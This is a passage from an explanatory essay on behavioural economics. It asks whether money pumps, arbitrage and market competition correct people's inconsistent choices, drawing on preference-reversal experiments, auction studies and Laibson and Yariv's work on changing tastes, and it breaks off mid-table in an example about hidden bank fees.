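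For example, suppose a recession reduces demand at the cinema to 180 − 10*p* tickets. The best price drops to £9, at which 90 people come and the cinema takes £810. If the owner leaves the price at £10 out of inertia, 80 people come and the cinema takes £800. The owner loses only £10, or just over 1%, and would struggle to tell that from an ordinary bad week. But attendance has fallen by 20 instead of 10. If every business in the country behaved like this, inertia would double the fall in sales while costing each business about 1% of its takings. Anyone whose job depended on those sales would be harmed, but no owner would have a strong reason to prevent it.

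*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets, where classical theory predicts that a change in demand will change prices but not output. If some firms respond to higher demand by hiring more people and producing more, they lose little themselves, but total output moves with demand.

Inertia is an error but not necessarily an inconsistency, since the owner may just have failed to notice the recession. Akerlof and Yellen's other main example, money illusion, is closer to an inconsistency. It means judging sums by the number of pounds instead of by what the pounds will buy. Someone who accepts a 2% pay rise when prices are rising by 4%, but refuses a 2% pay cut when prices are steady, has responded in opposite ways to nearly the same fall in living standards. Each decision may cost them little, and no trader can profit from the inconsistency.

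### Losses that nobody sees

Joan's £6 bid costs her nothing when the price is £3. The person who avoids celeriac is missing out but cannot see it, and would change their mind if they knew more about what they were missing. Even if Joan knew all the auction's results, she would have no financial reason to change her bid.

Even a plain inconsistency can cause a loss that people don't notice. One rule of consistent choice is dominance, which forbids choosing an option when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. Tversky and Kahneman found that practically everyone obeyed this rule when two gambles were easy to compare. When the presentation obscured the comparison, most people chose the worse gamble. Playing it would probably not have corrected them, because they would have seen what it paid but not that the other would have paid as much or more.

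Experience can also mislead people by discouraging them from trying again. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid all stoves, including cold ones, and so never learn that most are harmless. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner who repeats what has worked and drops what has not will be biased against anything that at first looks worse than it is. Estimates that are too low tend to outlast those that are too high, as with the imaginary fruits in Delaney and colleagues' experiment.

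Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner's beliefs can become biased even if they only sample a disappointing option less often, without giving up on it completely. In his example, an option pays zero on average, with results that typically vary by about 1 in either direction. A learner tries it twice. If the average so far is above zero, they try it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. They then take the plain average of all the results.

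Suppose the first two results average +1. They sum to 2, and the next ten should add about zero, so the final average should be around 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, they sum to −2 and only one more result follows, so the final average should be around −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad starts shift the final average more. Over all possible starts, the learner's final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end up believing the option is worse than it is.

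More careful reasoning only partly removes the bias. Denrell also considers learners who start from accurate general expectations and revise them exactly as probability theory requires. When they sample promising options more, most of them still end up with estimates below the average they started from. A minority end up well above it, so the errors average out to zero, and the bias fades as samples accumulate. Denrell cites evidence that the effect matters outside theory, including studies that use it to explain why people underestimate others' trustworthiness. Somebody who wrongly distrusts a stranger never deals with them and so doesn't discover the mistake, whereas misplaced trust is soon corrected.

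Avoidance could preserve an inconsistency as well as false beliefs like these. The student who lost 149 points to Lichtenstein might have decided to stop trading with psychologists. That would have prevented further losses but left his preference reversal unchanged. Punishment can therefore stop an agent from being exploited without making it more consistent.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner gives up less quickly. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

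Avoidance can also become a stable pattern between people. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone does the best they can given their beliefs about the others, and all those beliefs are correct. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-confirming equilibrium*, asked what happens if people learn about each other only by watching what they do, and so never see how others would have responded in situations that didn't arise. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone still does their best given their beliefs, but the beliefs have to be correct only about situations that do arise.

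For example, suppose an employee would value a raise at £500 and would pay £100 to avoid the embarrassment of being refused one. They should ask if the chance of success is above one in six. The employee puts it at 5% and doesn't ask, though the manager would in fact agree at once. Every month the employee expects no raise without asking, and gets none. They could hold this false belief for their entire career without seeing any evidence against it.

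Fudenberg and Levine also point out that different people's beliefs can be wrong in different ways. One employee might be sure that the manager would refuse politely, while another is sure that she would lose her temper. They cannot both be right, but neither will find out unless one of them asks.

The theory deals with false beliefs, but an inconsistent set of beliefs would be just as safe from correction. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 95% chance that the manager would refuse and a 10% chance that she would agree. These add up to 105%, but 10% is still below one in six, so the employee stays silent and never gets an answer that could test either number. Asking once would get an answer, but if the employee expects only one chance to ask, asking seems not worth the risk by their own figures.

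People can also overlook a loss even when they can see its cause. Seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida, an Indonesian island near Bali, plant pieces of raw seaweed, called pods, along the sea floor. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Farmer Decision-Making and Technology Experimentation in Indonesia* reports that the seaweed takes 35 to 40 days to grow. This allows nine or ten crops a year, so a farmer with ten years' experience may have seen nearly 100 harvests. The farmers choose the size of every pod they cut, but 86% of those in the sample could not say what size they used or what size they thought best.

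*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) explains this with a model in which people learn only about what they pay attention to. A farmer who doesn't think pod size matters won't keep track of it, and so cannot discover that it matters, however many harvests come in. The researchers ran a field experiment with 232 farmers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*. Trials suggested that the farmers were especially far from the best pod size. Access to the trial data did not change what they did, and they changed only after the researchers gave them summaries pointing out the relationship they had missed.

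The farmers made this mistake repeatedly, and the trials suggest that it was costing them money. It persisted because they never connected the loss to its cause, which the correction-rate model counts as a failure to trace losses. This was again an error rather than an inconsistency, so the farmers could not have found the best pod size by examining their own opinions. Still, the case suggests showing an inconsistent agent the two judgments that conflict, because a record of its losses may not be enough to correct it.

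More feedback can also make people's decisions worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010), Otto and Love studied a task in which choosing the option with the better immediate reward reduced people's earnings over time. Some participants also saw what the other option would have paid each time. They did considerably worse in the long run than participants who saw only their own rewards, because the extra information kept drawing their attention to the short-term option's appeal. The task tested long-term planning, not consistency, but it shows that information about missed rewards helps only when those rewards reflect what is best for the person overall.

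### Mistakes that luck rewards

A mistake sometimes pays off, which can teach people to repeat it. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017) reports this in an online game, of which 6,537 people played 48,336 rounds in total. Each round had 7 or 15 boxes containing different amounts of money. Players opened the boxes one by one, could not go back to an earlier box, and won only if they stopped on the one with the most money.

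A player who knows how the amounts are distributed should stop when the current amount is the highest so far and high enough to keep. Even perfect play wins only 62% of seven-box games, so a win or loss is weak evidence of how well someone played.

Suppose the second-last box is the best so far, and 70% of all boxes contain less. A player who stops there has a 70% chance of winning. Carrying on is a mistake because it wins only if the last box is better, but that still happens 30% of the time.

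Goldstein and colleagues compared players who had searched for too long in their first game. Those who had won anyway were less likely to stop on most box values in their second game than those who had lost. The same happened in reverse with players who stopped too early, as the ones who got away with it were more likely to stop early again. By the fifth game, these differences had almost vanished, and players who had begun with misleading feedback did as well as those who had begun with helpful feedback. (About half of all players had left before their fifth game, so the comparison covers only those who kept going.)

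A lucky mistake usually stops succeeding if it is repeated. In the example above, the chance of winning by mistake twice in a row is 9%, and five times in a row about 0.2%. The game also gave players nearly everything that Tversky and Kahneman said learning requires. Results were immediate, players could start another game straight away, and after each game they saw the contents of every box and how far they had fallen short. Someone who makes a lucky mistake in a decision they face only once sees the misleading good result, but not the later results that could correct it.

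The players were making errors of judgment, but an inconsistency can also make money, and not always by luck. If the agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain only sells tickets, it makes a certain 20p each time someone buys one of each. For the same reason, commercial bookmakers deliberately set odds that imply probabilities adding up to more than 100%. They know that these odds are prices, not beliefs, but if an agent mistook them for its beliefs, nothing in its accounts would reveal the mistake.

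## Do people become consistent once their inconsistencies cost them money?

In a handful of experiments, researchers have acted as the trader and taken money from people whose choices were inconsistent with the prices they gave. Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles on preference reversals and similar inconsistencies and found only four such tests. They also checked 107 articles on money pumps and Dutch books and found no case of anyone repeatedly losing money through cyclic preferences. The direct evidence on how losing money affects consistency therefore comes from studies of preference reversals.

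### Experiments that took people's money

In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people carry out losing trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted (a preference reversal), then asked them to choose and price the same bets again. According to Arkes and colleagues, people who faced at most two of these trades made 39 reversals beforehand and 5 afterwards. In a group with no limit on trades, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

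In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) spread the losses over more rounds. People reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first, half as often after three rounds of arbitrage, and less than 5% of the time after nine. These figures are consistent with about a fifth of the remaining reversals disappearing each round. In Cherry and Shogren (2007), all but 2 of 54 people stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

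The earliest of the four experiments, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien in 1985, had a weaker result. Arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%, but people went on reversing about as often. For example, someone who prefers the P bet but prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5 loses $2 each time a trader exploits them. If they lower the price of the $ bet to $4.22, they lose only $1.22, or 39% less, but they still put a higher price on the bet they turned down. The market discipline hypothesis allows for partial corrections like this one. Reversals were also fairly rare in this experiment to begin with, which left less to correct.

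Loomes and colleagues are not surprised that people learn quickly in these conditions, because the loss is obvious and comes within minutes of the answers that caused it. In terms of the correction-rate model, the researchers raised the chance of exploitation to nearly 1 and made the loss very easy to trace, a combination found in few situations outside a laboratory.

### Costs that were too hard to see

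Real money has a much smaller effect when nobody carries out the trades that exploit an inconsistency. In many preference-reversal experiments, a participant names the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, and the experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as their price, they sell for the amount offered. Otherwise they keep the bet and play it. As in Joan's auction, asking too much loses money only when the offer lands between that price and what the bet is worth to the participant.

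Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, and someone who prefers the P bet prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5. If $3 is the right price for the P bet, then the $ bet is worth less than $3 to them, because they like it less. Asking $5 for it therefore costs them at least 20 cents on average.

The economist Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that inconsistent choices in experiments cost participants too little to make them think harder. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews his estimates, which put the expected cost in one experiment at about 0.6 cents per decision. Each decision in that experiment had only a 1 in 18 chance of being played for real, and the cost was about 12 cents when it was.

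Braga replies that nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a person, so Harrison had probably calculated the smallest loss that would fit people's answers. If the $ bet in the example is worth only $1 to its owner, asking $5 for it costs them 80 cents on average, four times the minimum. People can also lose money without reversing, because someone who overprices both bets by the same amount may rank them correctly and still miss good offers.

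Harrison also doubled the cost of overpricing by halving the range of the random offers, and people reversed about as often as before. Braga suspects that they had never noticed the cost, because most experiments play out only one decision, at the end. He suggests playing out every decision immediately. If he is right, the arbitrage experiments worked at least partly because people could see what they were losing, and larger stakes alone would not have had the same effect.

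Some researchers think ordinary incentives do more than this. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing experiments and found that incentives for honest answers brought choices and prices closer together overall. They concluded that people with stable preferences who sometimes make mistakes could have produced the results. But people may have become more consistent because the money at stake made them answer more carefully, not because they had learned from a loss.

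### Repeated auctions without a trader

In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, 175 students traded two bets in 33 groups of five or seven. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18, and the P bet gave an 81% chance of £4, so they were worth £3.42 and £3.24 on average. Each group bought and sold each bet in separate auctions of six rounds, in which the middle bid or asking price set the market price. After each round, the students found out the price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets.

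Buying and selling prices moved closer together. In the first round, students wanted an average of £1.46 more to sell the $ bet than they would pay to buy it, and by the sixth round this gap was 53p. For the P bet it shrank from 60p to 40p. The gap in market prices shrank more, from £1.65 to 20p for the $ bet, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Both results fit the market discipline hypothesis.

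Preference reversals hardly changed. In a classic reversal, someone chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher; a counter-reversal is the reverse.

| | Selling, round 1 | Selling, round 6 | Buying, round 1 | Buying, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic reversals | 49 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Counter-reversals | 10 | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 59 | 61 | 49 | 53 |

Loomes and colleagues looked at students near the market price, who have the least room for error. In the last round of selling, 58 students set asking prices within 50p of the market price for both bets. Of these, 29% made a classic reversal, compared with 24% of all students. This counts against the market discipline hypothesis, under which these students should have been corrected most.

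One inconsistency shrinks and the other survives, perhaps because they have different causes. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people who ask for too much or bid too little are often haggling out of habit. Haggling doesn't work in this kind of auction, and a seller who misses a good price may realise the mistake. Preference reversals seem to come from the way people work out a price, so even someone who understands the auction perfectly can give the £18 prize too much weight.

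The auction also gave the students little reason to reconsider. They did not see the bets played between rounds, so a student who paid £4 for the $ bet did not learn whether that was too much. Nobody traded with the students to exploit the conflict between their prices and their choices. Reversals persisted, which fits the weak claim but does little to test the effect of punishment.

Studies of markets outside the laboratory have also produced mixed results. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that markets make individuals more rational. But List had found in 2002 that even professional sports card dealers could value a set of cards less when it contained extra cards.

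### How shaping can pass for learning

A shrinking gap between buying and selling prices can be misleading, because shaping, the tendency to move bids and asking prices towards the last market price, can close it alone. Suppose five people sell a bet in an auction where the lowest asking price wins and the second-lowest sets the price. Another five people buy the same bet in an auction where the highest bid wins and the second-highest sets the price. After each round, everyone moves their bid or asking price a quarter of the way towards the last price in their auction.

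| | Round 1 | Round 6 | Market price throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers ask | £3, £4, £5, £6, £8 | £3.76, £4, £4.24, £4.47, £4.95 | £4 |
| Buyers bid | £1, £2, £3, £4, £5 | £3.29, £3.53, £3.76, £4, £4.24 | £4 |

In the first round, the median seller asks for £2 more than the median buyer offers. By the sixth round the difference is less than 50p, and with more rounds it would nearly disappear. The ten people have only copied the price, though someone who looked only at these medians might think they had discovered what the bet was worth to them.

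The distortion arises because a second-price auction takes its price from one end of the range of bids or asks. Most sellers have asked for more than the price, so shaping pulls their asks down, and most buyers have bid less, so it pulls their bids up. Loomes and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Knetsch, Tang and Thaler auctioned coffee mugs in groups of ten. When the second price counted, buyers bid more over time and sellers asked for less. When the ninth price counted, buyers bid less and sellers asked for more. How much a person values a mug should not depend on which bid sets the price, so at least one of these trends did not come from people discovering their preferences.

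Loomes and colleagues limited this problem by using the middle bid to set the price, so that shaping would pull equally from above and below, and by comparing market prices as well as individual bids. Shaping draws people's bids towards the price without moving the price itself. In the example above, the two people who set the price already bid £4, and nobody else's bid moves past theirs. Shaping within each auction therefore cannot explain why the gap in market prices fell from £1.65 to 20p in their experiment, so this fall is better evidence of learning.

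Shaping can also make preference reversals disappear. People can't disagree much about the value of the P bet, which pays at most £4, but they might reasonably value the £18 $ bet at £2 or at £6. A low market price will therefore tend to lower asking prices for the $ bet more than for the P bet, which removes classic reversals whether or not anyone has noticed a mistake.

In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people sell bets in second-price auctions with immediate feedback. The usual reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, people's prices were generally consistent with their choices, and classic reversals no longer outnumbered counter-reversals by more than chance. But Loomes and colleagues point out that asking prices in this experiment followed earlier market prices, and the second-lowest asking price set the market price. The results after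 five repetitions were different when people priced the bets on their own, against random offers. The auction may have taught people to be consistent, or it may only have given them a market price to copy.

The evidence for shaping is mixed. Loomes and colleagues had found it in earlier auctions for lotteries, and the experiments with vinegar and with high-priced lotteries also support it. List and Shogren (1999) found only a small effect in auctions for sandwiches that might carry harmful bacteria, and none when people had fuller information. In some experiments, something other than shaping seems to account for most of the change in behavior.

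### Removing one reversal and creating its opposite

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, ran two experiments with repeated auctions. A moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal, but with more experience people began to show the opposite reversal. They seldom followed market prices when bidding, but often lowered their bids after a bad result.

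A $ bet loses often. In a pair that several experiments have used, the $ bet loses $1.50 25 times in 36, while the P bet loses $1 once in 36. Someone who plays each bet five times has a 99.7% chance of losing at least once on the $ bet, but only a 13% chance on the P bet. If every loss lowers the price they put on a bet, the price of the $ bet will keep falling while the price of the P bet barely changes.

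Once a person's price for the $ bet falls below their price for the P bet, they become consistent if they prefer the P bet, but inconsistent if they prefer the $ bet. People respond to their losses, but they learn only that the $ bet often loses, not that their price and their choice conflict, so nothing stops the price from falling too far.

The figures from Loomes and colleagues show a similar pattern, although their students had not seen the bets played. The number of students who asked for more for the $ bet than for the P bet fell from 133 in the first round to 112 in the sixth. Only 7 of this net fall of 21 came from students who chose the P bet and so needed to change their prices to be consistent. The other 14 came from students who chose the $ bet, whose higher price for it had been consistent with their choice. The number of students whose asking prices matched their choice fell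 from 98 to 95.

People can also become consistent by changing their choice instead of their price. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) had participants choose and price a set of bets, play one decision for real, and then repeat all the tasks. They reported only a small improvement. In one group, the share of P-bet choices in which people priced the other bet higher fell from 54% to 48%. Braga recalculates the results as shares of all choices and finds that these classic reversals fell from 33% to 18%, while counter-reversals rose from 6% to 8%. The two measures differ because people chose the P bet about 60% of the time in the first run and 38% in the second. Many had apparently switched to the bet they were already pricing higher.

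How one judges such results depends on what counts as an improvement. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* starts from the idea that a person whose preferences vary from moment to moment will sometimes reverse in either direction. His model can explain the even mixture of reversals that some experiments find after repetition and feedback, but it can reproduce the usual excess of classic reversals only with assumptions that are hard to justify. If an even mixture counts as an improvement, Cox and Grether's participants improved because they lost a bias, even though they still made some inconsistent choices. The market discipline hypothesis sets a higher standard, since people who correct their costly errors should make fewer of them, not just spread them more evenly.

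### Lessons learned without a loss

If the strong claim is right, a person who loses money on one pair of bets should correct their answers for that pair but keep reversing their preferences on other pairs.

In the arbitrage experiments, losing money on some choices made people more consistent in others. In Chu and Chu's experiment, people who had lost money on one set of tasks avoided exposing themselves to the same trades in new ones. Cherry and colleagues found that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical choices, where no trader could take anything from them, including choices that involved lotteries over experiences in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

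In one version of Cherry and Shogren's 2007 experiment, according to Loomes and colleagues, the researchers explained money pumps using hypothetical examples, and nobody lost money. The explanation had similar effects to real losses, and participants changed their answers after learning how an inconsistency could cost them money.

This is strong evidence against the strong claim, but weaker evidence about how widely people apply a lesson. The new tasks mostly had the same form as the old ones: people chose between two lotteries and named a price for each. Someone who sees that the price of a bear-watching lottery should match their choice can fairly easily see the same about a cash lottery. Noticing a cycle in their preferences between jobs would be much harder. The explanation may also have worked as a warning, so that people avoided reversals because they expected somebody to exploit them.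 If so, they were responding to expected punishment, even though none came.

Other experiments reduced reversals without mentioning a trader. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* compares hypothetical gambles with gambles that researchers played out without paying the winnings. When the gambles were hypothetical, random mistakes could not explain the difference between people's choices and their prices. Playing the gambles out changed the answers enough that random mistakes could explain it. The suggested reason is that people keep score and care about the result even when no money is at stake.

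Kim and Hoffman ran a study without even a score. Before making any decisions, 42 people watched the researchers play each of two bets ten times, while another 35 went straight to the decisions. Among those who chose the P bet, 7 of the 26 who had watched put a higher price on the $ bet, compared with 9 of the 16 who had not, leaving out ties. Counter-reversals did not increase. The groups were small, so chance may account for some of the difference.

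Kim and Hoffman think that people who had not watched the draws priced the P bet too low because they gave too much weight to its small chance of a loss. But among people who chose the P bet, those who had watched asked for an average of $5.16 for it, even though it never pays more than $4. Those who had not watched asked for an average of $3.94. The people who had watched may have ranked the two bets more consistently, but many of them must have asked far too much for the one they preferred.

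These results are also a slight problem for the weak claim, because experience seems to have made people more consistent without costing them anything. People who keep score may feel a bad result as a small punishment, which would explain the effect of playing out gambles but not the effect of only watching. If Kim and Hoffman are right, ordinary information about the odds can sometimes remove an inconsistency that comes from misjudging them. The auctions run by Braga and colleagues suggest that this kind of experience doesn't reliably make people more consistent, since the results of the bets first removed one inconsistency and then produced another.

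### Consistent, or just wary of long shots?

People in the arbitrage experiments might have become consistent, or they might have learned only to put low prices on $ bets. Cherry and colleagues observed that people stopped reversing by lowering the values they stated, mainly for the $ bet. In the 2007 experiment, people also lowered their valuations of other unlikely prizes, outside any preference-reversal task. They may have realised that they overvalue long shots in general, or they may have become wary of anything resembling the bet that had lost them money.

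The price of the $ bet was probably the right thing to change. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found that a large proportion of classic reversals come from overpricing it. In the final round of the auctions run by Loomes and colleagues, students still asked an average of £4.14 for a $ bet worth £3.42 on average, although people who choose directly between a gamble and a sum of money usually avoid risk. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) found fewer reversals when people valued a bet by naming an equally attractive chance of winning a prize instead of an amount of money. This happened without anyone having to lose anything, and it suggests that naming a sum of money is part of what makes people overprice the $ bet. Lowering that price would then be at least a partial correction.

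Arbitrage also discourages overcorrection, which a run of bad luck does not. If someone prefers the $ bet but prices it at $3 and the P bet at $5, a trader can sell them the P bet for $5, give them the $ bet in exchange for it, and buy the $ bet back for $3. The person loses $2, just as they would with a classic reversal. This may be why the arbitrage experiments ended with few reversals, while the auctions run by Braga and colleagues ended with reversals of the opposite kind.

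However, these trades test only whether a person's prices rank the two bets in the same order as their choice. Someone who prefers the P bet and prices it at $3 can protect themselves by pricing the $ bet at $2.99, whatever they think it is worth. Suppose they would still rather have the $ bet than $4 in cash. Their $2.99 price agrees with their choice between the bets but conflicts with their choice between the $ bet and the cash. A trader could buy the $ bet from them for $2.99 and sell it back to them for $4, but a trader who ran only the original three trades would never discover the conflict.

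## How often does ordinary economic life exploit inconsistency?

In the arbitrage experiments, the traders were researchers who had measured people's inconsistencies and then set out to exploit them. In ordinary economic life, somebody has to find the inconsistency and make the right offers in the right order before a rival makes a better offer. Researchers have found very few cases of this. Firms earn a lot from their customers' mistakes, but usually by simpler means than a money pump.

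### Looking for the victims

Arkes and colleagues found only four tests of what a preference reversal costs, and they found nobody who kept losing money through cyclic preferences. Their searches also covered two other inconsistencies.

One such inconsistency is framing, where people reverse a choice because somebody describes the same options differently. Arkes and colleagues examined the relevant studies in a large 1998 review and 237 later articles that cited it. The only harm they found was indirect, in negotiation exercises where business students' grades could depend on how many deals they reached.

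The other inconsistency is letting an irrelevant option change a choice. For example, someone might pick a £2 coffee over a £3 one, but switch to the £3 coffee when a £5 one is added to the menu, even though they don't buy the £5 one. Arkes and colleagues found 200 publications on the rule against this, and none showed that breaking it had left anyone worse off.

In October 2011, Arkes and colleagues also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested 10 studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one new study deserved a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found something similar with real payoffs. Neither study tested whether people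 would keep betting this way once a trader exploited them.

Arkes and colleagues caution that the lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have looked for it, found nothing and been unable to publish. Exploitation outside the laboratory would also be hard to document, because a victim who hasn't noticed it can't report it and the exploiter has no reason to.

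In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for harm from inconsistent beliefs and found none. They surveyed 133 men at a conference, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. If 5% of men have the cancer and 10% would test positive, the chance that a man with a positive test has cancer must be half the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. Answers of 34% and 68% would be consistent, and so would 10% and 20%, but 70% and 70% would not.

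The men with consistent answers were no more accurate than the others, and inconsistency had no detectable effect on whether a man had taken the test. That decision depended more on advice from doctors and relatives than on the men's own beliefs about the risks. If a belief does not guide a decision, an inconsistency in the belief cannot make the decision worse, so it cannot cause a loss that might lead the person to correct it.

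### Exploiters get in each other's way

A forum post called *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests several reasons why examples are scarce. The right conditions may be too specific, each trade may earn too little, or people may tell the trader to go away. Another explanation, from economists, is that competition between traders removes the profit.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops compete to sell apples and charge everyone the same price. If they believed that only one farm's apples would save them, and the farmer knew it, the mistake could be ruinous.

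Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general result of this kind for people whose preferences change over time. Laibson illustrates it with a consumer called Naif, who has 3 portions of food for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday. Write *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* for what she eats on each day. On Monday and Tuesday she tries to maximise:

*Monday: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)*

*Tuesday: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃*

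Because of the logarithm, ln, each extra portion on the same day adds less than the one before. On Monday, Naif cares equally about Tuesday and Wednesday and expects to keep doing so. But when Tuesday comes, she cares twice as much about Tuesday as about Wednesday.

A trader with no competitors can exploit the change. On Monday the trader sells Naif extra food for Wednesday at the highest price she will pay, and on Tuesday buys food for Wednesday from her at the lowest price she will accept.

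| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naif starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, after Monday's trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, after Tuesday's trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Many traders, after Monday's trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Many traders, after Tuesday's trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

With one trader, Naif ends up with less food on all three days. On Tuesday, for example, she gives up 0.54 of a Wednesday portion and gets only 0.38 of a Tuesday portion. But a rival could offer her 0.45 and still make a profit, and another could offer 0.5. In Laibson's example, this undercutting ends when portions for different days trade one for one. Naif then swaps half a portion from Tuesday to Wednesday, changes her mind, and swaps it back without losing any food.

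The theorem assumes that prices are known in advance and don't change, as Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, explain. Let *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* be the prices of a portion on each day. Every trade at these prices exchanges things of equal value, so trading never changes the total value of Naif's food:

*p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃*

Trading at fixed prices cannot reduce this total, so it cannot leave her with less on one day unless she has more on another. This holds whatever she believes about her own future behaviour.

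Laibson and Yariv's theorem covers preferences that change over time, not cyclic preferences, but undercutting should also make a money pump based on a cycle unprofitable. If one trader charges £1 for each swap of A for C, C for B and B for A, a rival can charge 50p. With enough rivals, the price should fall until it barely covers the cost of making the swap, and the agent can keep going round the cycle for almost nothing.

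### Protection from exploitation is protection from correction

Naif finishes with the same food she started with, so she has no financial reason to change her preferences or to predict them better next time. A market that protects people from exploitation also removes one of the main ways they could discover their inconsistencies.

This undermines an argument economists have used to rule out inconsistent preferences. Laibson describes two versions of it. In one, inconsistent people go bankrupt and so stop affecting the economy. In the other, money pumps are rare, so the preferences that would allow them must be rare too. But Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of Dutch books does not distinguish people with standard preferences from anyone else. The fact that Arkes and colleagues searched and found nothing is therefore poor evidence that people are consistent.

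An outsider may not be able to see the inconsistency either. Selden and Wei show that some people with changing tastes consume exactly what a person with fixed preferences would. Naif is one of them, because she eats the same meals as someone who always maximises *ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃*. An observer who saw only her meals, and not her change of plan on Tuesday, would have no evidence of inconsistency.

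However, competition does not guarantee good results. Suppose Naif starts with 2.5 portions for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1.5 for Wednesday. If she can trade freely at one portion for one, she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so no trader has taken anything from her. Yet by her standards on each of the three days, she would have been better off keeping what she had. She ate an extra half portion on Monday because she expected to leave more for Wednesday than she did.

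### When the protection fails

Trading costs can bring the losses back. If each trade costs Naif 0.01 portions, moving half a portion to Wednesday and back leaves her 0.02 portions short. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trades are costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. Someone who knew on Monday that she would reverse the trade on Tuesday would not pay to make it. When trading is free, these wrong beliefs do no harm.

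The theorem also assumes that what a person eats on one day does not affect how much she values food on another. Selden and Wei describe a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv in which this assumption fails. In a version with round numbers, a woman cares on Monday only about how much money she will have left for Wednesday. If she has £90 on Tuesday, she will spend £80 and leave £10. If she has only £50, she will spend none of it. On Monday she therefore does best to throw £40 away, even though every price she faces is fair. (These numbers come from Tuesday preferences of *ln(½c₂ + c₃) + c₂*, with amounts in hundreds of pounds.)

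Contracts are a more common way around the protection. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, consider borrowers who overestimate their future self-control. Suppose a lender advances £140 and gives the borrower a choice of repayments:

- £100 next month
- £45 next month and £95 the month after

When she signs, the borrower expects to repay £100 next month rather than £45 then and £95 later, because it is cheaper. But suppose that when next month comes, she counts later payments at half their value. The slower option then feels like paying £92.50, so she takes it and repays £140.

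If the lender can raise money at no interest, it only breaks even, as competition is supposed to ensure. The borrower still took out the loan expecting to repay £40 less than she did, and would probably have borrowed less if she had known. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, the borrower needs to misjudge her self-control only very slightly for this to happen, because the lender can make the slower option just tempting enough for her to choose it. A borrower who predicts her own behaviour correctly gets a contract that helps her stick to her plan.

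### How firms profit from mistakes

Online auctions provide some of the clearest evidence of sellers gaining from an inconsistency. Laibson describes an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, who ran 80 auctions on eBay and varied how they split the price between the winning bid and shipping. They took an average of $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, when they charged $3.99 for it. Bidders who cared only about the total would have lowered their bids by $3.99 and paid the same either way.

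Different people may have bid in different auctions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But bidders as a group paid $2.60 more for the same goods because of how the seller presented the price. The seller made one sale at a higher price rather than running a money pump, and a buyer who had not seen the other auctions could not have known that the price was higher.

Many firms charge for extras that customers don't think about when they buy the main product. In one of Laibson's examples, a printer cost $29.99, but printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost about $2,400. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they knew the ink cost per page when they bought the printer. Overlooking a cost is an error rather than an inconsistency, but the example shows why even competing firms may not correct their customers.

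Suppose a bank account costs £60 a year to run. Half of a bank's customers pay £80 in fees they did not expect, so the bank can break even by also charging everyone £20. The other half avoid the unexpected fees, which takes effort they would pay £10 to be spared. A rival bank charges £60 and has no hidden fees.

| Yearly cost to a customer | Bank with hidden fees | Bank without them |
|---|---|---|
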